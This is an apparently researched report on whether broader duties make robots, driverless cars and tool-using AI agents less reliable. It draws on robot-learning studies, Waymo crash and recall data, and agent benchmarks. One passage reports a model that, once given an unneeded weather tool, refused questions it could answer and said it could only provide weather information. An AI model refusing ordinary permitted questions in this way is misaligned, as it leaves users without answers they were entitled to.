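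The researchers tried three ways of learning from practice. The simplest trained the policy to imitate its own successful attempts. The other two used a critic, a second network that estimates how well a movement is likely to turn out. In one, the policy stayed the same and proposed 32 movements, and the critic picked the one it rated highest. In the other, the critic's scores guided changes to the policy.

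When tested on tasks they were trained on, single-task policies did slightly better on average than policies trained on many tasks. But these averages cover different sets of tasks, because the single-task policies were trained on four tasks in total and the broadest policy on 144. Although the researchers matched the sets for difficulty, a small gap between the averages is weak evidence that broader training made a policy worse at any particular task.

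With the method where the critic selects movements, one run on 16 tasks also needed 2.9 times fewer training steps than 16 separate runs to reach a similar improvement.

The difference was much larger on tasks that no policy had practised. Single-task experts became worse than the starting model at picking up unfamiliar objects. Practising enough tasks with a critic raised success by up to 58 percentage points for familiar objects in new scenes, and by up to 39 points for new objects. Imitating successful attempts raised success much less, and often lowered it for new objects.

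The kind of variety mattered too. Practice with one object in 16 scenes hardly helped with new objects, while practice with eight objects, each in one scene, helped with both new objects and new scenes. A new scene mostly changes what the cameras see, but a new object may need a different grip. Practice with spatulas, for example, seems to have helped with knives and forks.

Some losses did not show in the averages here either. After practice on 144 tasks, the method with the best average, in which the critic guided changes to the policy, succeeded on 12 per cent of attempts to pick up wine bottles, well below the starting model's rate. The method that left the policy alone and let the critic choose reached 44 per cent, despite its lower average across all tasks.

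When Korniak and colleagues repeated the experiment on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that have less in common, broad practice looked worse. The experts had a larger lead on their own tasks, and policies trained on up to 64 tasks did not improve on tasks they had not practised. When the critic picked the movements, practice on 64 tasks barely improved even the practised ones. All of this work was in simulation and started from a generalist policy, so it tests the breadth of later practice and does not show what happens when a policy learns everything from scratch.

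### Where specialists kept a large lead

Lee, Heo and Yang (2026), in *UniDex-ViTac*, found a much bigger gap. They trained a simulated robot hand to grasp ten household objects, lift them at least 20 centimetres and hold them for three seconds. Ten specialists, one per object, had an average success rate of 94.3 per cent, while one generalist trained on all ten averaged 68.3 per cent. The generalist was about 4 to 5 points behind on a bottle of bleach and a power drill, but on a mug it succeeded in 48.0 per cent of attempts, compared with 94.8 per cent for the specialist.

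The comparison favored the specialists. They had a recorded human movement to follow and information available only in a simulator, such as the object's exact position, weight and friction. The generalist had only what a real robot can sense: a depth camera, its own joint positions, and four signals showing whether each fingertip was touching something. A specialist with only those inputs might have scored well below 94.3.

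Two other results suggest that the extra information does not fully explain the gap. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a single policy on all ten objects, with the specialists' inputs, network design and rewards. It had as many training updates as the ten specialists combined, but its success rate at the end of training was only 56.0 per cent. A policy trained by imitation averaged 53.4 per cent when the researchers gave it each object's identity and exact position, and 58.4 per cent when they added the touch signals as well. Learning ten objects at once seems to have been hard in itself, though the 56.0 per cent comes from one training run and the researchers measured it differently from the final scores.

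The best generalist learned from 10,000 successful attempts by the specialists, and it did better than the policy that practised on all ten objects directly. Physical Intelligence also used specialists to train its generalist. Comparing specialists and generalists only on performance therefore leaves out part of the specialists' value.

Breadth can also mean controlling several robots. Spraggett (2025), in *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies*, trained one policy to stand simulated humanoids up after a fall and compared it with specialists for seven robots between 48 and 81 centimetres tall. On the tallest, NUGUS, the shared policy succeeded 61 percentage points more often than the specialist, which had mostly failed to learn the skill. The shared policy did worse on the other six robots, by 20 points on Wolfgang, 18 on another, and less than 15 on the remaining four, where the differences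 were not statistically clear.

Breadth probably did not cause Wolfgang's deficit. The shared policy trained on only six of the seven robots, and Wolfgang was almost certainly the one left out. The policy succeeded more than 58 per cent of the time on every robot, and in Spraggett's other tests, Wolfgang was the only robot on which a shared policy succeeded more than 42 per cent of the time without having trained on it.

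The shared policy also received no label identifying the robot it was controlling, so it had to infer this from how the body moved. If each policy trained for the same 600,000 steps, as Spraggett's description suggests, the shared one also had about a sixth as much practice per robot as a specialist. Adding labels or training for longer might close some of the gap, but Spraggett did not test either.

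### How far these rates are from industrial use

The best kind of policy for a task depends mainly on how much data the task has and how much the conditions will vary. When demonstrations are few or the surroundings change, the evidence favours a general model fine-tuned on the task. When a simulator supplies unlimited practice and nothing about the task will change, a single-task model loses little by being specialised and may do better. Using a general model without fine-tuning is the riskiest choice, unless its training data contain many good examples of the task and labels that distinguish them from the bad ones.

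Success rates are low in the broadest tests. When Nasiriany and colleagues trained four kinds of model on 300 kitchen tasks, the best, Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, averaged 20.0 per cent over 50 test tasks. Its success rate was 43.0 per cent on single skills, such as opening a drawer, 9.6 per cent on sequences it had been trained on and 4.4 per cent on sequences it had not. Much of that drop comes from the length of the test sequences, some of which had as many as 15 steps.

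Adding tasks one after another was worse still. The same group first trained a model on 65 single skills, and it succeeded in 41.5 per cent of attempts. They then trained it on three sets of progressively longer tasks without returning to the earlier ones, and its success rate on the original skills fell to 10.6 per cent. A company that wants to give a working robot new jobs would have to keep retraining it on the old ones or use a separate copy of the model for each job.

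The best generalists do far better on familiar tasks. Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90 per cent for tasks in the training data and range from 60 to 80 per cent for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. In one test, the model folded shirts with a type of arm it had never used for laundry and succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Ten experienced operators controlled the same arm remotely and succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. They were also using it to fold shirts for the first time.

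Even a 90 per cent success rate would be poor for a factory. A robot that packs one item a minute for an eight-hour shift would fail on 48 of its 480 items. At the 94.3 per cent that the grasping specialists reached in simulation, it would fail about 27 times, and at the grasping generalist's 68.3 per cent, about 152 times. To fail only once per shift, it would need a success rate of about 99.8 per cent. None of the specialists or generalists in these studies has shown a rate close to that across its tasks, and 50 trials per task would be too few to show it.

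A real factory can make the job easier than these experiments did. The Toyota team point out that they could raise or lower success rates just by changing how much the starting positions varied. An operator can similarly narrow the conditions in which the robot has to work, whichever kind of policy controls it, by fixing the lighting, presenting every item in the same place and keeping unfamiliar objects off the table.

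## What happened when driverless cars and working robots were given wider duties?

A taxi company can't control a city the way a factory can keep its lighting constant and people away from a robot, but it can choose where and when its cars drive. Engineers working on automated driving record those limits as the operational design domain, their name for the operating domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, takes its definition from J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving. The domain is the set of conditions in which a system is "specifically designed to function", which can include places, weather, times of day and kinds of road or traffic.

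J3016 also sorts driving systems into levels. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, describes them in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). At Level 2, a person has to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. At Level 4, the car does all the driving without supervision, but only inside its operating domain. Level 5 would mean driving in all conditions, and no such car exists. Guidance from the University of York adds that a car must detect when the conditions of its operating domain no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either by giving control to a human driver or by putting itself in a position of minimum risk. A taxi with nobody at the wheel has to reach a safe state by itself, for instance by stopping at the roadside.

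Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, offers the best evidence on what happens when an operating domain grows, because it publishes its driverless mileage, which other companies do not, according to IIHS. Its driverless taxis first carried the public in Phoenix in 2020, then in San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. Waymo later added Atlanta and other cities. It began offering rides on freeways in November 2025, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

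### Crash rates as the service grew

The table shows the number of crashes with a reported injury per million miles, whoever was at fault. Waymo bases the human benchmark on police records from the same counties, adds an allowance for unreported injuries, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. All the figures exclude freeways.

| Place | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Waymo's rate to December 2025 | Waymo's rate to June 2026 | Human benchmark, June 2026 |
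|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.58 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.77 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.90 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.65 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | not shown | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.71 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Each rate covers all the miles Waymo has driven, so old miles dilute any recent change. Subtracting Waymo's December figures from its June figures isolates the first half of 2026. In the four cities with figures for both dates, the cars had about 54 injury crashes in 92 million miles during that period, or 0.59 per million, down from 0.71 per million up to then. The rate fell in each city, so the improvement doesn't come from adding an easy city to the average.

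However, the cars may have been driving on easier streets. The human benchmark for all locations also fell, from 3.90 to 3.77. Because this benchmark reflects where the cars drive in each city, the most likely reason is that Waymo spread into areas where people crash less. Waymo had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers at both dates. On surface streets, the service grew by more than half in six months with no sign of becoming more dangerous and little sign of becoming safer relative to people.

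Waymo's injury crash rate fell in Phoenix and San Francisco, the two cities where it has operated longest. The rate was 0.82 per million miles when its cars had driven about 21 million miles there, according to Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer*, and 0.61 by June 2026. The rate of crashes in which an airbag went off rose from 0.23 to 0.31 per million miles, but the earlier figure is based on only about five crashes.

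These results can't separate the effect of wider duties from that of better software, because Waymo changed both at once. Its published rates also pool all software releases, since splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group. To measure the effect of scope alone, Waymo would have to keep the software the same while adding new streets, then compare crash rates on the old streets before and after. The figures do show that any harm from widening was small enough for other improvements to offset it.

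### How far to trust the human comparison

IIHS independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in the same places from 2021 to 2024. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. These reports include scrapes that few people would report to the police, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers.

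IIHS's results by city differ from Waymo's. IIHS found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports its largest reduction of any city in San Francisco, at 90 per cent. The two comparisons count different crashes over different years, and Waymo's weighting raises the human benchmark where its cars spend more time on dangerous streets. Any claim that the system performs better in one city than another therefore depends heavily on the choice of benchmark.

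Waymo also compares well with human drivers on insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, Waymo had 86 and 90 per cent fewer, so newer vehicles explain little of the gap.

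Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal reports from all driverless operators and found that 52 per cent of the driverless vehicles that crashed had no passenger. Because an empty car has nobody inside to hurt, Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42 per cent of the difference between driverless and human crashes in how often someone is injured. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbags are down by a similar amount. Speed also affects injury rates. TechSpot reported that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 per cent for human drivers.

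### What a fleet average can hide

Suppose a fleet has 30 injury crashes in 50 million miles, a rate of 0.60 per million. The company then moves 1 per cent of those miles to a new kind of road, where its cars crash five times as often. Expected crashes rise from 30 to 31.2, and the rate rises from 0.60 to 0.62. Chance alone often moves a count of 30 up or down by five or six, so nobody watching the average would notice the increase.

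Waymo's performance varies by situation. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes, 96 per cent fewer than the 404 expected from the benchmark. In front-to-rear crashes, the reduction was only 48 per cent. Jang's results suggest that other drivers cause most of these. A human-driven car in a rear-end crash is as likely to be behind as in front, but in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were behind about an eighth as often as they were in front.

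Waymo's published crash rates exclude freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them for a statistical comparison. Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. Recalls, in which a company reports a safety defect to the regulator and fixes it, give a better view of both. Because Waymo owns its cars, a recall usually means a software update.

### School buses

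American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars began breaking this rule in September 2025. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the fault to a software release that August. The cars already had a feature to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while children might still be crossing.

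Two duties, keeping clear of a bus and standing still for it, did not conflict until an update to a shared part of the system. The conflict did not require a larger operating domain. This resembles the deployment claim, in which extra duties add rules that may seem to apply at the wrong time. It also shows that a company can't assume an old duty still works after changing something else.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars in November 2025 to prioritize staying stopped for school buses. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault. But its cars continued to pass school buses after the update. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for one and rightly asked a remote worker whether the bus had its signals on. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator,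 reports that the worker wrongly answered no and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, most of them after the fix. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because schools close for the summer and some violations, including the first known case in 2025, don't lead to a citation.

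### Floods and roadworks

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but kept going. It failed to stop safely at the edge of its operating domain, as a Level 4 car is supposed to. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo made the domain smaller while it worked on a permanent fix, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. SFist (2026) reported that about two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

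The problems on freeways followed more directly from wider duties. In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo then took its cars off freeways.

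NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise the roadworks, and sometimes gave more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, so that one duty again overrode another. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. It began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, and Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that public rides returned in Phoenix first.

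Thirteen incidents within about seven months of opening freeways to passengers suggest that the system was less dependable there than its record on city streets implied. Estimating the difference would require knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove and how many roadworks they passed correctly. The recall covered only cars able to drive on freeways without a driver, so limiting where the cars could drive protected the rest of the service from this fault. Waymo could stop using freeways and keep carrying passengers on ordinary streets, which is a practical advantage of adding conditions one at a time.

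### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla took the opposite route. From the start, it sold a driver-assistance system for use on most kinds of road, but the owner had to watch and be ready to take over. Tesla aimed to remove this supervision later.

Official data can't show which approach produced the more reliable driver. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Tesla accounts for most of the crash reports involving Level 2 systems, and attributes this more to the size of its fleet than to higher risk per mile. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, so there is no official crash rate for Tesla to compare with Waymo's.

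Even with the mileage, the crash rates would measure different things. A Waymo's rate includes mistakes that no driver was there to correct, while a Tesla's depends on both the software and the driver. Suppose a supervised car makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its driver catches 99 out of 100. It would crash once every million miles. If the driver stopped paying attention, the car could crash up to a hundred times as often with the same software. IIHS warns that supervising is monotonous and that many drivers trust these systems too much, so drivers may get worse at supervising as the software improves. Tesla owners can also choose when to switch the system on, and may do so mostly on easy roads.

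### Robots in factories and warehouses

A traditional factory arm has a very narrow operating domain. It repeats a programmed movement, usually behind a fence, on parts that arrive in the same position each time. A warehouse picking arm has to handle goods of many shapes. Makers of humanoid robots and general-purpose arms promise machines that can switch between jobs.

There is much less evidence on how these robots perform at work than there is for cars. NHTSA's reporting rule covers vehicles, but warehouses have no similar duty to publish how often someone frees a stuck arm or picks up a dropped parcel. Figures for uptime and success therefore come mainly from companies that make or use the robots. Uptime can also mislead, because a robot may run all day with a person helping it every few minutes. Comparing the number of human interventions per thousand picks of the same goods before and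 after a robot took on another job would be more useful.

Physical Intelligence's tests of its generalist don't fill this gap, because they measured performance in trials rather than over months of paid work.

The school-bus fault has a close parallel in robotics. In Nasiriany and colleagues' simulated kitchens, a model lost most of its original skill after further training on longer tasks. A warehouse that updates its robots to handle a new product should therefore retest them on the old products before putting them back to work.

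## Does giving a software agent more tools and duties make it less reliable?

Software agents are well suited to testing the deployment claim because their duties can be widened without changing the model. An office can do this in minutes by connecting another tool and adding a few lines of instructions, whereas a warehouse robot usually has to be retrained for a new job.

### One step of an agent's work

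Suppose the shop's office assistant receives a request to refund a broken lamp. At each step it reads its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the conversation so far. It then decides whether it needs a tool and, if so, chooses one and fills in the arguments (details such as the order number and the amount). The tool runs, and the agent reads the result before the next step. An added tool can cause an error at any of these points.

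An agent with more tools has more tool descriptions to read. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, an announcement from November 2025, gives the example of an agent connected to five workplace services with 58 tools between them. The descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens before the agent receives a request. New duties also bring new rules, which may conflict. The refund desk might allow refunds of up to £50 without approval, while the finance team requires a manager to approve every payment. The refund program is given only the first rule, but the office assistant is given both and has to work out which applies.

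Choosing gets harder when tools resemble each other. The 100 artificial tools in *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) include several kinds of decoy:

- near-duplicates, such as one tool that searches for emails and another that searches for email IDs
- tools for a related job, such as creating an event when the task is to change an existing one
- tools that the agent can't use yet, such as one that updates an event whose ID it has still to find
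- risky tools, such as those that delete a file or send an email
- tools from unrelated work, such as payments or web analytics

Because some tools can do lasting damage, an extra tool can raise the cost of an error as well as its likelihood.

An agent can pick the right tool and still get the arguments wrong, because one service may require a date as 2026-12-05 and another as 5 December. In Anthropic's internal tests, adding sample calls to the tool descriptions raised accuracy on complicated arguments from 72 to 90 per cent. The samples also give the agent more text to read, which an operator has to weigh against the gain in accuracy.

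Finally, the agent has to judge whether to believe the result. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models tools that timed out, renamed their outputs or contradicted one another. Every task could still be solved, such as by trying again or checking another source, but every model solved fewer than 60 per cent of them. GPT-5.4 solved 45 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 41 per cent. GPT-5.4 solved 73 per cent of the tasks with altered output formats, but only 35 per cent of those with conflicting sources. The study did not vary the number of tools, but an agent connected to more services will meet more of these faults.

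### How small errors add up

Errors compound over tool calls just as they did in the fifty-step office project. If a single error ruins a 20-call task, an agent that gets each call right 99 per cent of the time finishes 82 per cent of tasks. If extra tools lower its accuracy per call to 97 per cent, it finishes 54 per cent. A drop that looks trivial in a test of single calls can therefore make an agent too unreliable for long tasks.

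The calculation assumes that the agent never recovers from an error. If it notices and repairs half of its errors, the success rates per call become 99.5 and 98.5 per cent, and the success rate over 20 calls falls from 90 to 74 per cent. The harm that extra tools do to a long task depends heavily on how well the agent notices its mistakes.

Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, measured how errors spread through chains of tool calls in which each result determined the next correct call. They tested each step twice, once after a correct history that they supplied and once after the model's own earlier calls. On six-step tasks, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, made 57 per cent of its calls correctly after the correct history but only 18 per cent after its own. The experiment could not detect recovery, because a call counted only if it matched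 the original correct path, and a model that had left the path could not work out the values needed to rejoin it. Larger models made few mistakes on the same tasks, and Qwen3.6 27B made none in 298 steps.

### The effect of one unneeded tool

Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) ran a very simple test of the deployment claim in *When Tools Get in the Way*. They wrote 500 easy questions in ten subjects, such as which atmospheric layer contains most weather, and asked six models each question with and without a tool. The tool was related to the subject but didn't help answer the question. For the weather questions, it looked up current conditions in a city.

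| Model | Correct with no tool | Correct with an unneeded tool | How often it called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Llama often called the tool for no reason. Flash-Lite rarely did, but it stopped answering some questions it could answer without the tool. For example, it correctly named the anemometer when it had no tool, but once it had the tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It behaved as if the added tool had narrowed its job. The losses were largest where the tool's function was closest to the question, such as when a model with a tool for definite integrals was asked for an indefinite one.

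A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's score from 23.4 to 64.4 per cent, and another model's by as much as 45.6 points. The instruction also made models use the tool somewhat less when they needed it. Since two of the six models lost almost nothing without the instruction, the effect looks like a habit from training that developers can remove. The experiment compares no tools with one, so it doesn't show how adding a tool affects an agent that already has fifteen.

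### The same tasks with every tool

General AgentBench, the test in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, more closely resembles moving a job from the refund program to the office assistant. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave ten models the same long tasks in two settings. In the domain setting, a model had only the tools for that kind of task. In the general setting, it had the tools and instructions for all the domains at once, without being told which kind of task it faced. Each model did every task three times in each setting. The table gives the published averages, out of 100.

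| Model | Domain tools only | All tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.9 | 47.1 | −23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.4 | 45.0 | −7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.7 | 39.1 | −16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.4 | 32.4 | −27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3 | 30.5 | −31% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.5 | 30.9 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.9 | 37.0 | −10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 36.6 | 26.1 | −29% |
| Qwen3-Next | 36.4 | 32.6 | −10% |
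| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.9 | 29.7 | −10% |

All ten averages fell, but the 7 per cent loss for Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably comes from an averaging mistake. For the eight models from other companies, both columns pool the tasks within each of four domains, then weight the domains equally. For the two Claude models, the first column is the plain mean of the seven test sets. With the same method in both columns, Sonnet barely changes, from 45.1 to 45.0, and Haiku falls from 46.1 to 39.1.

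Sonnet's average stayed steady, but its scores on some tests changed a lot. Its score fell from 96.1 to 72.9 on MCP-Bench, whose tasks require many calls to real-world tools. It rose on two web search tests, from 16.2 to 23.1 and from 45.0 to 56.9. Haiku, Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek-R1 also improved on at least one search test.

The researchers traced these gains to tools from other domains. In one example, an agent had to find a particular language model on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. With only web search, it took six rounds and learned little beyond the model's name. With every tool available, it searched the site's catalogue directly with one tool and retrieved the model's full record with another. An operator who had removed tools that seemed irrelevant would have removed the two that were best for this task.

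In a simulated customer service desk, the effect of adding tools and duties depended heavily on the model. GPT-5's success rate fell from 60.0% on the service desk alone to 32.0% with every tool, and GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 63.0% to 26.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 55.0% to 54.0% and Sonnet from 49.0% to 48.0%, differences too small to mean anything with 50 tasks. GPT-5 ranked second of the four on the service desk alone but third with every tool, so a company that relied on narrow tests could easily have chosen a model that did worse than the others in broader use.

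### Confusion or sheer length?

Adding tools also adds text, and a model might do worse simply because it has more to read. The researchers checked this in two ways, both with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They first counted how often it called tools from the wrong domain:

| Tasks | Calls to tools from other domains | Score with domain tools | Score with all tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday web tasks | about 50% | 42.3 | 32.3 |
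| Customer service | about 40% | 50.0 | 38.3 |
| Hard-to-find facts | about 13% | 10.0 | 6.5 |
| Jobs in a computer terminal | about 9% | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| MCP-Bench | about 8% | 81.4 | 66.6 |
| Fixing software bugs | about 5% | 18.0 | 14.0 |

The researchers conclude that the wrong tools misled the model in customer service and everyday web tasks, and that the longer context is a more likely cause where the model rarely called those tools. But calling another domain's tool isn't always a mistake, as the Hugging Face example shows. A low number of these calls doesn't rule out confusion either, since Flash-Lite lost most of its answers in Paturi and colleagues' test while rarely calling the tool.

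For the other check, they shortened the tool list from 42,000 tokens to 24,000. They cut each description to a line, then removed the descriptions, and finally removed tools that no successful run had used. Scores on the tool-calling tasks stayed between 34.8 and 35.9 per cent, so context length alone seems to explain little of the loss on those tasks. The check did not cover terminal jobs, where the score fell by nearly half although the agent made few stray calls, and it did not test a list shorter than 24,000 tokens.

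Another of the group's results is evidence against length as the main cause. The group gave all ten models three established tests of working with long texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average on these tests, 68.8, but still lost 27 per cent of its score when it had every tool. Sonnet averaged 48.8 and lost almost nothing when it had every tool.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell most on calculations using figures scattered through long documents, from 61.3 to 24.0. These tasks originally came with no tools and needed none. GPT-5 scored 64.0 on them in both settings. Gemini's drop fits the finding by Paturi and colleagues that three Gemini 2.5 models did much worse with a tool they didn't need.

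### More tools or longer tasks?

Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Guardian Agent Bench* that performance declines steadily as the number of tools increases. Most of the team work at Vectara, which sells an agent platform. Their test has 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. An agent succeeds at a scenario only if it makes the right calls in the right order and gives a correct answer. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 78.2 on scenarios with one tool and 62.3 on those with seven. The team also grouped the scenarios by number of turns, with a new turn beginning when a call needs the result of an earlier one. In that grouping, Claude's score fell from 82.3 with one turn to 51.2 with seven.

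The scenarios were probably not equally hard. Each had its own small set of tools, and the agent might need all of them. In one published example, a customer asks for every order from the past 30 days, and the agent needs all three of its tools to identify the customer, get today's date and list the orders. A scenario with seven tools may therefore involve a longer task, whereas a fair test of breadth would add six unneeded tools to a task that needs only one. Longer tasks could explain part or even most of the decline with more tools.

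The kinds of failure support the same conclusion. Opus 4.5 left out a required call in 46 to 48 per cent of its failures and chose the wrong tool in only 14 to 15 per cent. An agent has more chances to leave out a call when a job needs more of them, even if it never confuses two tools. Weaker models chose the wrong tool more often, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in about a quarter of its failures.

Scores also fall less with added turns than they would if failures simply compounded. If Opus 4.5 succeeded on each turn 82.3 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would complete only 26 per cent of seven-turn scenarios, about half its actual score. Some of its one-turn failures probably have causes that don't repeat at every turn, such as a misunderstood request or a badly worded final answer.

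Naik and colleagues also had a second model check each proposed call for missing arguments, skipped tools and irrelevant actions. With these checks, Opus 4.5 passed 30 of the 151 scenarios it had previously failed in one software framework, and failed 2 of the 429 it had previously passed. Adding safety instructions to the prompt raised its score by only 0.4 points. A one-sentence instruction helped much more in Paturi and colleagues' test, perhaps because their models had misread the limits of their job, while Opus 4.5 more often skipped part of the work.

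### Letting the agent search for tools

Tool search can give an agent access to thousands of tools without making it read every tool's description. The agent starts with a search function and perhaps a few tools it uses constantly. When it needs another tool, it searches with a description of it and gets back a handful of matches. The agent still has access to every tool, but it chooses from a short list at each step.

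Anthropic tested tool search, which lets a model look up tools as needed instead of loading the full list, on its own models with large tool libraries. It raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49 to 74 per cent and Opus 4.5's from 79.5 to 88.1 per cent, and cut the amount of text that tools added by 85 per cent. The announcement gives no details of the tasks, and the company was selling the feature, but gains this large suggest that long tool lists had been making the models much less accurate. Anthropic expects less benefit with fewer than ten tools, or when an agent uses all its tools in every session.

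The newer model gained less because it handled the full list much better to begin with. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, on 250 tasks with 36 groups of tools connected, tool search used 47 per cent fewer tokens but was no more accurate than showing the model every tool, VentureBeat reported. Because the tests differ, this is only weak evidence that long tool lists hurt accuracy less as models improve. Still, the losses in General AgentBench, which tested models from 2025, shouldn't be assumed to be the same for newer models.

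Search also adds a new way to fail, because the right tool may not be in the results. The chance of choosing correctly is

P(right tool in the list) × P(agent picks it, if it is there)

A longer list raises the first factor and tends to lower the second. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, measured both at Meta. They ran keyword searches over 370 tools for 120 requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick exactly one tool from each list of results.

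| Tools shown | Right tool in the list | Picked when in the list | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average, varying by request | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The figures of 93.1 and 87.1 per cent cover different requests, although the group emphasises the drop between them as evidence that extra tools confuse the model. A short list tends to omit the right tool when the request is hard to match, and the 93.1 per cent figure excludes requests where this happens.

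A fairer comparison uses only the 78 requests for which the search ranked the right tool first, so that every list included it. Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly for 96.2 per cent of them with the variable list and 94.9 per cent with five tools, a difference of one request. A few extra tools did little harm, and the five-tool list did slightly better overall because it included the right tool more often.

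The quality of the search matters more than these differences in length. When Repantis and colleagues replaced keyword matching with a method that compares meanings, lists of five tools included the right one for 97.5 per cent of requests.

Larger collections of tools are harder to search. *RATED* (Chen and Liao, 2026) collected 5,172 real tools and tested search methods on realistic requests. The best method put the right tool in the top five 84 per cent of the time, and the paper's own method did so 74 per cent of the time. The paper's method was better at avoiding broken tools. In a simulated outage affecting 30 per cent of the tools that the requests needed, it chose a failed tool 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 86.2 per cent for an older search method. Arcade, which sells tools for agents and so has a stake in the result, tested Anthropic's search on about 4,000 tools and reported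 that it found the right one only about 60 per cent of the time.

An agent can search again if the first results look wrong, so it can still complete a task after missing the right tool. But it may settle for a tool that looks close enough. An agent that never searched again and had a 98 per cent chance of finding the right tool for each call would complete at most 67 per cent of 20-call tasks.

### Dividing the work among several agents

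A company could instead build several specialised agents, each with its own tools and rules, and have a dispatcher, which might be another language model, send each request to one of them. This has the same weakness as tool search, because if the dispatcher picks the wrong agent, that agent probably lacks the tools to carry out the request.

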